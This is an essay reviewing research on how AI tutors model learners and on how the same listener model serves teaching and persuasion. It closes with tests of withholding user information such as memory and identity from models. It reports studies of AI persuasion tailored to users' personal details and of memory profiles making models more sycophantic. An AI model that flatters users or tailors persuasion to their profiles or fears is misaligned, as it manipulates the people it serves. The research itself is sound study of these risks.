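Education researchers were measuring the value of adapting to individual students long before chatbots existed. Some of their trials change only the information a tutor has about a student and keep the rest of the lesson the same, which few persuasion experiments have done.

### How a tutor models a learner

Tutoring software usually models a learner by knowledge tracing, which means estimating from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. For each skill, the software stores the probability that the student has mastered it, and updates that probability after every answer. The update depends on three rates:

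- the slip rate, the chance that a student who has the skill still gets a problem wrong
- the guess rate, the chance that a student without the skill gets it right
- the learning rate, the chance that a student without the skill picks it up from the problem

Suppose the software thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a child can add fractions with different denominators. The slip rate is 0.10 and the guess rate is 0.20. If the child gets a problem right, the new probability is

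(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27/0.41 = 0.66

The child may also have learned something from the problem. With a learning rate of 0.15, the probability that the child knows the skill rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.71. A second correct answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. If the first answer had been wrong, the probability would have dropped to 0.05, then risen to 0.19 after the same adjustment for learning. The software can keep setting problems on this skill until the probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95, and then move on.

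This learner model contains nothing about the child's age, personality or background, and little about the child's thinking. A child who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 gets the same update as one who understands the method but miscounts. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of model could also show programming students as never learning anything. They rarely get a problem right on the first try, often because of a typing error.

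Language models can read a student's working, which could give them a much richer estimate of the learner's state, but few AI tutors have an explicit learner model. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Twenty modeled the learner's state explicitly, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome. A tutor that is given information about a learner may not use it. Adak and colleagues cite a test in which language models adapted only weakly to students' errors.

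### Human tutors and older software

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom famously claimed that four weeks with a human tutor raised scores by two standard deviations compared with a classroom (summarized in VanLehn, 2008). That would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the class.

Later estimates are much smaller. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives these figures from a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who builds tutoring software.

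| Tutor | When it gives feedback | Gain over no tutoring, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | After the final answer | 0.31 |
| Step-based software | After each step | 0.76 |
| Human | At any point | 0.79 |

Even 0.79 may be too high for tutoring in ordinary schools. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies that estimated the effect of human tutoring at 0.32. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) notes that effects can shrink when schools offer tutoring to many more students and measure the results with standardized tests.

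The review's main surprise was that reducing the grain size of feedback, or how much work a student does between tutor responses, helped only down to the level of single steps. VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that tutoring keeps improving the more often tutor and student interact. But software that asked about the reasoning behind each step did no better than software that only checked the step, and neither did human tutors. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* illustrates this with a physics student who can either call a human tutor or use Andes, a program that checks each step of the homework.

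Feedback on each step makes a mistake easier to find. If a child adding 1/2 and 1/3 changes the denominators to 6 but forgets to change the numerators, answer-based software marks only the final answer wrong, and the child has to find the mistake. Step-based software catches it at the line "1/6 + 1/6", where there is only one thing to fix.

A human tutor can also notice that a child is bored, remember last week's lesson and know that the child's parents are divorcing. If such knowledge were very valuable for teaching, human tutors should have beaten step-based software by more than 0.03. Perhaps it isn't valuable, or perhaps most tutors don't use it well. *When is tutorial dialogue more effective than step-based tutoring?* (2014) gives some support to the second possibility. A program that discussed physics in very small steps taught more than Andes, but only when it also had effective rules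 for choosing its next move.

### When the best lesson depends on the student

A learner model is most useful when different students need different lessons. In the best-known case, the expertise reversal effect, help suited to novices can hinder more advanced learners. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named this finding in 2003. A worked example spares a novice from handling too many unfamiliar ideas at once. Someone who already knows the method has to read an explanation they don't need, and may learn more by solving a problem.

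In a hypothetical class, half the students are novices and half are advanced. Worked examples raise novices' scores by 12 points and advanced students' by 3, while unaided problems raise them by 6 and 8. Giving everyone examples produces an average gain of 7.5 points, and giving everyone problems produces 7. Giving novices examples and advanced students problems produces 10, so the learner model adds 2.5 points over giving everyone examples. The targeting gain in persuasion is calculated the same way.

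The learning-styles hypothesis makes a similar prediction about a stable trait. It holds that people have preferred ways of learning, such as from pictures or words, and learn more from lessons that match. To support the hypothesis, an experiment has to find a crossover, in which each type of learner does best with a different lesson.

| Points gained (invented numbers) | Lesson with diagrams | Lesson in words |
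|---|---|---|
| Crossover: visual learners | 10 | 6 |
| Crossover: verbal learners | 6 | 10 |
| No crossover: visual learners | 10 | 6 |
| No crossover: verbal learners | 9 | 7 |

In the second pair of rows, visual learners benefit more from diagrams than verbal learners do, but the teacher should still give diagrams to everyone.

In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed research on learning styles and found very few experiments that could detect a crossover, in which learners with different styles do best with different teaching methods. Several of those experiments contradicted the learning-styles hypothesis. A 2024 meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger found an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations from matching instruction to learning style, but only about a quarter of the outcome measures showed a crossover, and many of the studies were of poor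 quality. Watanabe, Kumoi and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format*, used AI-generated lessons to test a different kind of style, how people learn from experience. Learners' styles made no detectable difference to which format taught them more, though learning was self-reported.

The record of learning styles closely resembles that of trait-based targeting in persuasion. In both cases, people with the same label differ in ways that matter more than the label, and one good lesson or message often works best for nearly everyone. But learning styles may be a bad way to classify students, so their failure is not direct evidence about whether a voter's party or age is a good guide to what will persuade them.

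Students' interests may be a more useful trait. *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025) reports that students understood English texts better after a language model rewrote them to suit the students' interests. *Learning in Context* (2025) also reports better outcomes from lessons personalized by interest, but it compares them with standard lessons written by people, so the rewriting may have helped regardless of the personalization. If interests do matter, it's probably because they motivate students, since they don't affect which mistakes a student makes when adding fractions, for example.

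Background may also matter less than what students do. In an experiment with 318 university students, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that prior knowledge and university ranking were much weaker predictors of exam scores after controlling for how students used the AI. This is only a correlation, but a tutor can observe how a student is working without a profile of the student.

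### Whether AI tutors work at all

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of generative AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected had designs strong enough to test cause and effect, and 42 of those covered tools for students. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review could not establish whether any gains last over the long term or which features of a tutor matter most.

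Two trials from 2025 had very different results. Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. The students' median gain with the AI tutor was more than double their median gain in the class. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 Turkish high school students practice math with GPT-4 or without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

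Students could type the same things to both versions of GPT-4, so both versions could get much the same information about them. The harm apparently came from giving students the answers. The version that withheld answers did better, but it also had guidance from teachers, which may explain part of the difference.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between AI and human tutors. Its 2,383 participants received either an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, or an hour of unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. They were statistically equivalent to human tutors overall, though not on the verbal questions alone.

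Seeing and hearing the student over live video didn't give the human tutors a clear advantage over the AI tutors, which had only text. But both kinds of tutor received the student's mistakes from an earlier test, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without that information.

AI can also teach without a clear picture of any one student. Walker and colleagues describe an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 students, in which those who used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those with standard lessons. The Gemini students worked in pairs on objectives their teachers set, so Gemini was usually responding to two children at once. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that general access to AI raised scores on a test a week later by 0.21 standard deviations.

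An AI tutor can learn little about students who don't talk to it. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

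### Same diagnosis, different help

A trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British math platform, comes close to separating the effect of diagnosing a mistake from the effect of discussing it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports results for 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, some received a pre-written hint about the misconception behind that answer. Others had a text conversation with a human tutor or with LearnLM. LearnLM received an explanation of the same misconception, and a human tutor checked each of its messages before sending it.

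| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right at any point in the rest of the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The written hints were also matched to the student's mistake, so the gains came from something else about the conversations. The gains in the first row are probably exaggerated, because students were retrying a question they had just discussed. On the next unit, the advantage over hints was 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM.

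LearnLM's instructions contained nothing about a student's earlier sessions, so it couldn't greet returning students the way one human tutor said she liked to. Its students still did 5.5 points better on the next unit than those with a human tutor alone, though the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. Remembering students evidently didn't give the human tutors a large advantage. The people checking LearnLM's messages could have added what they remembered, but they sent 76% of the messages with at most a couple of characters changed.

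Asher and colleagues separated the two more directly. They taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences. After a mistake, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also saw a generic explanation, and a third saw both plus an AI's explanation of their particular error. A fourth group talked with an AI that asked guiding questions until they corrected the mistake or ran out of turns.

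The personalized explanations had no detectable benefit over the generic ones. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.28 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible. People in the personalized group also saw the generic explanation, which may have made the personalized text redundant.

Participants who had guided conversations corrected 64% of their errors during them. On harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two groups that only read explanations (P = 0.048). Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. But these participants did no better on two other kinds of problem, and they spent 13.3 minutes on the lesson, compared with about 7 for the other groups.

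*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial of 269 trainee teachers in which adaptive feedback improved their written reasoning slightly more than static feedback did. The effect (f² = 0.017) equals about a quarter of a standard deviation if the groups were the same size. In a trial of 199 college students in the Stanford review, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those whom the AI first gave encouragement and hints.

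It's also unclear how much of the benefit of guided conversation comes from responding to the individual. In one conversation from Asher's trial, the AI asked a participant to write the perimeter of an ordinary rectangle, then asked how a gate would change it. A worksheet could include both questions. But when the participant removed a whole side of the fence, the AI asked whether the gate really took up the entire side. A worksheet could include that question only if its writer had anticipated the mistake.

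### Adding an estimate of what the student knows

In live experiments, Khan Academy has given Khanmigo more information about students. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) measured whether students who had used the tutor got the next question right on their own.

| Information added | Change in next-question success |
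|---|---|
| The student's mastery of the current skill | No significant change listed |
| Mastery of the skills it builds on | 2.7% higher (±2.5) |
| Recent right and wrong answers | 3.4% higher (±3.8) |

When told how well a student had mastered the current skill, the tutor used simpler language and gave away the final answer 55% less often. The gain in the second row may come from extra teaching, because the researchers also told the tutor to review the earlier skills and show a worked example. The interval in the third row includes zero. For comparison, using a newer model to check the math raised success by 3.4% (±3.4). The researchers ran over 40 experiments and chose to report some that had moved their measures, so even these small gains are probably overestimates.

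The best evidence for learner modeling comes from Chung and colleagues, who gave 770 students at Taipei high schools the same five-month Python course and AI tutor. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from its estimates of the student's current mastery, highest achievable level and speed of learning. It based these estimates partly on how many serious attempts the student needed and what they asked the chatbot.

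The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam (interval 0.02 to 0.28). The advantage was 0.22 for beginners and 0.01 for students with some Python experience, although the difference between the two wasn't quite significant. The main analysis leaves out final-year students because the algorithm started a month late for them. Including them lowers the overall estimate to 0.11, which is not significant.

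The adaptive group completed no more problems but spent longer on them and made more attempts, so choosing the right difficulty may have worked mainly by keeping students engaged. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the gain, but their evidence comes from a pilot analysis of only 28 students. The researchers could have tested whether personalization mattered by giving some students the sequence the algorithm had chosen for somebody else, the teaching equivalent of false targeting. If those students had done just as well, the gain wouldn't have come from fitting the problems to the student.

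Results from earlier trials of adaptive problem selection vary. Of the 31 trials that Chung and colleagues list, 16 found a significant benefit (two of them only in some cases), 12 found none and three had mixed results. Many of the trials that found a benefit compared adaptive selection with a weak alternative, such as problems in random order, or also gave teachers extra training. Two small trials that used Bayesian knowledge tracing to choose school math problems found no significant benefit over simpler orderings.

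Learner models appear to help more in tests without students, but those tests are weaker evidence. *DeepTutor* (2026) reports that removing its tutor's memory of the learner mainly lowered the tutor's scores for personalization and fit, which is almost guaranteed when the test rewards personalization. *RegulaTutor* (2026) reports that its tutor's teaching score fell only slightly, from 3.34 to 3.20, when the tutor could no longer adapt its strategy.

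### How much each kind of adaptation contributes

Step-by-step feedback is the best-supported explanation for the benefits of tutoring. In VanLehn's review, students gained 0.76 standard deviations with step-based software and 0.31 with answer-based software, so responding to steps accounts for about 60% of the better program's effect. This figure is rough because it compares averages from different studies. The software needs the student's latest line of work, but it doesn't need to keep any information about the student after the problem is finished.

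Estimates of current knowledge seem to add less. The best single figure is the gain of 0.15 standard deviations in the Taipei trial, nearly all of it among beginners. The trial had no group without the AI tutor, so we can't tell what share of the tutor's total benefit this represents. Just telling a chatbot what a student has mastered has done little so far. A good lesson may also need less adapting than one might expect, since its author has already thought about common mistakes.

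For stable traits such as learning style, there's no good evidence of any contribution, with students' interests as a possible exception.

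## What teaching and persuading each need to know about a person

A tutor and a persuader both have to predict how what they say will change someone's beliefs. If they rely on the same prediction, a developer will find it hard to remove it from one and keep it in the other. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) formalizes this prediction for teaching, and changing one symbol in its formula makes it describe a persuader instead of a teacher.

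### One prediction, two goals

In their model, a learner is deciding between several hypotheses and starts by giving each one a prior probability, P(h). After seeing some evidence, d, the learner believes a hypothesis with probability

P_learner(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum over all h′ of P(d | h′) × P(h′)]

Here P(d | h) is how likely the learner thinks the evidence would be if h were true. The teacher knows which hypothesis is true, and chooses evidence according to how strongly it would make the learner believe that hypothesis:

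P_teacher(d | h) is proportional to P_learner(h | d)^α

This is the speaker's formula from the Rational Speech Acts model when all utterances have equal costs, and α plays the same role in both. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 rather than a high value because always picking the best evidence is ideal only for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner thinks.

In one experiment, students taught the position of a rectangle on a screen by marking two points inside or outside it. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in the rectangle's corners, which show how far it extends. After adjustment for area, 87% of the students' inside points were in the corners. There was no actual learner, so the students taught well with only a general idea of how people guess rectangles. Knowing about the individual learner becomes useful when learners start with different beliefs or interpret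 the same evidence differently.

A persuader can use the same formula but replace the true hypothesis with the one it wants the listener to believe. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, combine the two goals into one score for each possible statement u:

U = ln P(w | u) + β × ln P(w* | u)

The true state of the world is w, and w* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe. Both probabilities come from the same model of the listener. A speaker with β = 0 only teaches, and a higher β gives persuasion more weight.

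### A patient with a sore knee

Suppose a scan of a man's sore knee shows torn cartilage. Exercise would help him as much as an operation, but his clinic earns more from operating. He thinks there's a 50% chance that the operation works better and a 50% chance that exercise works just as well. He also assumes that the tear is causing his pain. The clinic can tell him one of three true things. The numbers are invented.

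| True statement | How likely he'd find it if the operation were better | How likely if exercise were as good | His belief afterwards that exercise is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A surgeon can trim the tear on your scan." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| "In a trial, people who exercised did as well as people who had the operation." | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67% |
| "Many people have a tear like yours and no pain." | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |

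A teacher and a persuader would both need to know that he blames the tear for his pain. A teacher would correct that belief by telling him that tears can be painless. A persuader who wanted him to have the operation would exploit the belief and mention the surgeon, which leaves him 67% confident that the operation is better.

Between these extremes, the best statement depends on β, although the model of the patient is the same throughout. A speaker does best to mention the painless tears if β is below 0.36, the trial if β is between 0.36 and 1, and the surgeon if β is above 1.

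Suppose the retired nurse has the same tear and is equally undecided. She already knows that painless tears are common, so hearing about them, or about what a surgeon can trim, leaves her at 50%. She takes trials seriously, and hearing about this one makes her 80% confident that exercise is as good as surgery. The teacher should therefore switch to telling her about the trial, while the persuader has nothing that would work on her.

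If the speaker can't tell the two patients apart and has time for only one statement, the teacher should tell both about the trial. Their average belief in the truth is then 73%, compared with 80% if the teacher knows who is who. The persuader does just as well by telling both about the surgeon, because that statement doesn't weaken the persuader's case with the nurse. Blinding the speaker therefore hurts only the teacher in this example. Different numbers could reverse this result, but the example shows that a teacher and a persuader can use the same listener model and depend on it to different degrees.

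The teacher can also work around blinding by telling both patients all three statements. If the patients treat the statements as independent evidence, both end up 80% confident in the truth. A persuader arguing for a false conclusion can't do this, because here the full set of facts favors exercise.

### Explanations adapted to the reader

Adapting an explanation to its reader might improve understanding, or it might only make people trust the explanation or agree with it. Many studies don't test understanding, so their results can't show which of these happened. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) notes that evaluations of simplified medical text have largely relied on automated readability scores. Two randomized experiments in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) concern how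 well people feel they understand.

Plain language helps a little even when it isn't adapted to the reader. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a trial in which 4,563 people read either original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini. The simplified versions raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) tested personalized summaries of medical research on 50 people without medical training. Participants first read three summaries written by experts. For each of three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary the model wrote in response to their questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones (interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). Personalization may not explain the difference,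 because participants could have learned from the conversation itself and always read the expert summaries first.

Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher, but their ratings were almost uncorrelated with their comprehension scores, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether they understood.

In a separate test by Chan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 supplied 55% of requested explanations when it received a reader's survey profile, up from 33% without one. However, the share of its explanatory claims that an AI judge could verify fell from 64% to 51%. The judge checked them against only five excerpts from medical papers, so an unverified claim may still have been true.

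Personal relevance doesn't guarantee better understanding either. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) gave 31 older adults stories about people trying to build healthier habits. Participants rated stories based on their own goals and obstacles as more relevant, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't report understanding them better. However, they rated their understanding of all the stories close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

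In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), 122 people wrote their interpretations of four everyday situations, such as choosing a phone plan. Software estimated which kinds of information each person emphasized, for example price or travel. Participants later read recommendations for leisure activities. Each recommendation had the same six sentences of explanation, and one of four methods chose their order.

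| How the study chose the order | Correct answers | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own profile | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| From another participant's profile | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| From the average profile of the other participants | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| A language model used the reader's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

Using another participant's profile is a form of false targeting, so the comparison isolates the effect of matching the explanation to the reader. Matching improved comprehension but had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation. If this result holds up, it is some of the best evidence that a user model can help people understand without also persuading them.

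But a 20-point gain is surprisingly large for reordering six short sentences. Munduku and Negre recruited participants through lecture halls and social media. Participants answered after the explanation had disappeared, so the order may have helped them remember it rather than understand it. With only 122 answers per method, the study could also have missed a 10-point change in acceptance.

### Advice from an AI

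People can also agree more with adapted advice without understanding their decision any better. In the September 2026 stock-picking experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three anonymous drug companies as investments, talked with GPT-5.4 about them and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance.

The researchers varied style and context separately. For style, the AI adapted its tone, punctuation and length to the participant's personality. For context, it tied every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job or income, and also drew on their values. The AI was always given the participant's initial ranking and reasons, so the experiment measured what the additional personal information contributed.

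With context, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. With style, 53.3% did, compared with 40.8% without it, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The context version used demographics and values together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The effect of context may be weaker than the rankings suggest. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The gap in ratings between the companies the AI ranked highest and lowest grew by 27.4 points without context and 27.6 with it, so context made almost no difference on this measure. Moving toward the AI's ranking also wasn't evidence of learning, because there was no correct ranking and the researchers didn't test whether participants understood the companies better.

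Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether personalization helps people make good decisions. Munduku and Negre cite studies by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which personalized explanations of recommendations made people more satisfied but could make their decisions worse.

Adapting to what people already know looks more useful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who already knew how to solve a problem could check an AI's answer without an explanation, while people who had no idea how did much better with an explanation than with the answer alone. This resembles the expertise reversal effect in teaching, although the researchers couldn't randomize how familiar people were with the problems.

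Broad traits are much weaker predictors of who will understand an explanation. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), age, gender, experience with AI and personality together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well people understood an AI system that explained its decisions.

### Which facts help with which task

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on teaching and persuasion. A dash means that none of the experiments discussed so far isolates the effect, though other research may have done so.

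| Fact about the person | Teaching | Explanation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current knowledge | Helps a little, mainly beginners | Probably helps | — |
| Misconceptions | Mixed: guided conversation helps somewhat, but explaining the student's own error did no better than a generic explanation | — | Probably helps with conspiracy beliefs |
| Vocabulary | — | Plain wording helps on average; no test of matching it to the individual | — |
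| Goals | — | Makes stories feel relevant; answering readers' questions may aid understanding | — |
| Stated reasons | Helps, if they include the steps of a student's work | Helped in one study that used past interpretations | Probably helps, but supplying them before a conversation adds little |
| Values | — | — | Mixed |
| Demographics | Little sign of a benefit | Little sign of a benefit | Little or no benefit in most experiments, more in short debates |
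| Personality | No good evidence for learning styles, the nearest equivalent | Little sign of a benefit | Raises ratings of some messages; effect on opinions unclear |
| Emotional state | — | — | One small study found an effect, but the AI's instructions also differed |
| Vulnerabilities | — | — | — |

The most useful facts for teaching are what students know and the steps they take, while the most useful for persuasion seem to be the person's own beliefs and reasons. A model can learn all of this from what people write in the conversation. The facts most likely to be in a purchased profile, such as age and occupation, seem to help little with any of the three tasks.

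One piece of contrary evidence is an analysis of 57 studies, cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, which found that printed health materials changed readers' behavior more when they matched readers' demographics, behavior and attitudes. But the materials used several kinds of facts about them at once, so the demographics may have contributed little.

The gaps for emotional state and vulnerabilities matter most for safety. A persuader who knew that the man with the sore knee was frightened of losing his job might be able to persuade him without any argument about cartilage. Testing this ethically would be hard because the experiment would have to exploit people's fears.

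### The argument from correcting misconceptions

A tutor correcting a child's mistake with fractions and a campaigner answering a nurse's objection to a sugar tax both work out what the person believes and say what would change it. A researcher who measured the lesson in the same way as the campaign would find that it had a persuasive effect. Some people therefore argue that correcting a misconception is a kind of persuasion, and that nobody can remove an AI's ability to persuade without also removing its ability to teach.

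The formulas support the view that teaching and persuading require the same knowledge of a person, because the teacher and persuader use the same P_learner. The dialogues about conspiracy theories also support it, since the AI reduced belief about equally whether its aim was to inform or to persuade. A clinic could turn a tutor that was very good at correcting mistakes about knees into a persuader just by telling it to teach that operations work better.

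Teaching can also influence people beyond the evidence it presents. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that direct instruction helps children learn the target material quickly but narrows the hypotheses they consider. A child who trusts the teacher to have shown everything important has less reason to look for more.

I think the argument is right about capability but proves less than it seems to about separability.

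The knee example shows why, because both speakers used the same listener model but only the teacher did worse without it. The argument also applies only to disagreements about facts. The nurse and the campaign could agree on everything the sugar tax would do and still disagree about whether it was fair, in which case there would be no misconception to correct.

### How teaching and persuasion can still differ

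A teacher and a persuader with the same capability still have different objectives, which are hard to detect from a single statement, especially a true one. A teacher would tell the nurse about the trial, but a speaker with β = 0.5 would say the same to the man with the sore knee. A better test is whether the recommendation changes when the facts do. If new research showed that the operation worked better, a teacher would start recommending it, whereas the clinic's persuader would recommend it either way. This test needs questions with known answers, so it works for questions about knee surgery or fractions but not for whether a tax is fair.

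The listener's beliefs about the speaker's objective matter too. If the man takes the statement about the surgeon at face value, he becomes 67% confident that the operation is better. If he thinks the speaker is a helpful teacher with α = 1, one round of the reasoning that Shafto and colleagues describe raises his confidence to 75%, because such a teacher would be less likely to mention the surgeon if exercise worked just as well. If he knows the clinic would say it regardless, he stays at 50%.

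People do make some of these allowances. Barnett and colleagues had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average, after a contestant with a known stake in the answer revealed one stick. Two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favored the contestant's side, their belief moved away from that side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants stayed at about 50. But all participants knew which answer the contestant wanted, and a chatbot's users may not know what it is trying to persuade them of.

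Teachers and persuaders can also use different facts about a person. A fractions tutor needs to see a child's working but doesn't need to know her family's income or her fears, so a developer could withhold those facts from an AI tutor with little effect on its teaching. Withholding such facts is less useful in medicine, where a good doctor also asks what patients want and what worries them. It also leaves the AI with the person's misconceptions and stated reasons, which both a teacher and a persuader can use.

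Finally, a teacher can let people inspect the reasons. A child can check the claim about fractions by cutting up a pizza. But showing people an AI's reasons doesn't always make them more careful. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked crucial information, yet they agreed with it more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% of the time with a brief version, 77.3% with none). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users who were given explanations looked less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, though they didn't accept more of the AI's advice.

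Noticing the influence may not be enough either. In the stock experiment, participants whose conversations used their personal context felt more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), yet they changed their rankings more often. Inspection would also have to cover what the speaker left out. The man with the sore knee could examine the statement about the surgeon and find nothing false, but he'd still need to hear about the painless tears.

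## Tests of withholding user information from a model

The simplest way to keep a model from using information about a user is to leave it out of the model's input. Developers can do this without changing the model itself, and most of the methods already exist as product settings or privacy tools. Researchers have tested them mainly for privacy and fairness. There is good evidence on how well they hide user information and what their drawbacks are, but very little on whether they make a model less persuasive.

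The methods differ in which of the four sources of user information they block, and an instruction to ignore identity blocks none of them.

| Method | Supplied profile | Memory of earlier sessions | Traits inferred from writing | What the person says now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply no profile | Blocked | Left | Left | Left |
| Switch memory off | Left | Blocked | Left | Left |
| Tell the model to ignore identity | Model still receives it | Model still receives it | Model still receives the cues | Left |
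| Redact names and attributes in messages | Left | Left | Mostly left | Stated attributes blocked, reasons left |
| Rewrite messages to hide traits | Left | Left | Partly blocked | Reasons left |

A developer can combine methods, for example by redacting stored memories as well as new messages.

### Switching memory off

Current assistants usually give the model long-term memory as text in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation (*PersistBench* (2026) tests models this way). *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes this stored memory from what a model learned in training and from what is in the current conversation. Turning memory off leaves out only the stored memory, so if the retired nurse does this, the model still has everything she has typed since the session began.

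Many users don't know what stored information they could switch off. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries. The system had created 96% of them silently, without the user's authorization.

Users may lose less than expected when memory is turned off. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine relevant memories about the person and one with none. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the instructions pushed the model to personalize wherever possible, people preferred the answer with memory 34.6% of the time and the one without it 49.3%.

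With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answers Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2 gave with memory, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by almost two to one. The researchers picked the queries where memory changed the answer most, so memory would matter less for typical queries. When ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they made the same choice only 68% of the time.

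Memory can backfire partly because models use it in the wrong places. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a user's stored preferences when writing to third parties, where some of those preferences are inappropriate. Even frontier models often applied those inappropriate preferences, and instructions to be selective didn't fully solve the problem.

Memory can also make models more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then asked models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without giving them a memory profile of each person. The profile made overly agreeable advice 45% more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more likely from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more likely from GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1.

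Some of this effect comes simply from having a long prompt. Gemini became 9% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. That is far less than the 45% increase with the profile, so the profile probably caused most of Gemini's increase. Switching memory off should therefore reduce sycophancy in some models, though it would make little difference in the newest of the five tested.

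### Telling a model to ignore who is asking

An instruction costs nothing and leaves the information available for when it's needed. Unfortunately, models are bad at ignoring what they have read.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran each case with neither to get the model's blind answer. They compared this with its answer when the prompt included race and gender along with instructions to disregard them. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in log-odds of saying yes.

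| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |
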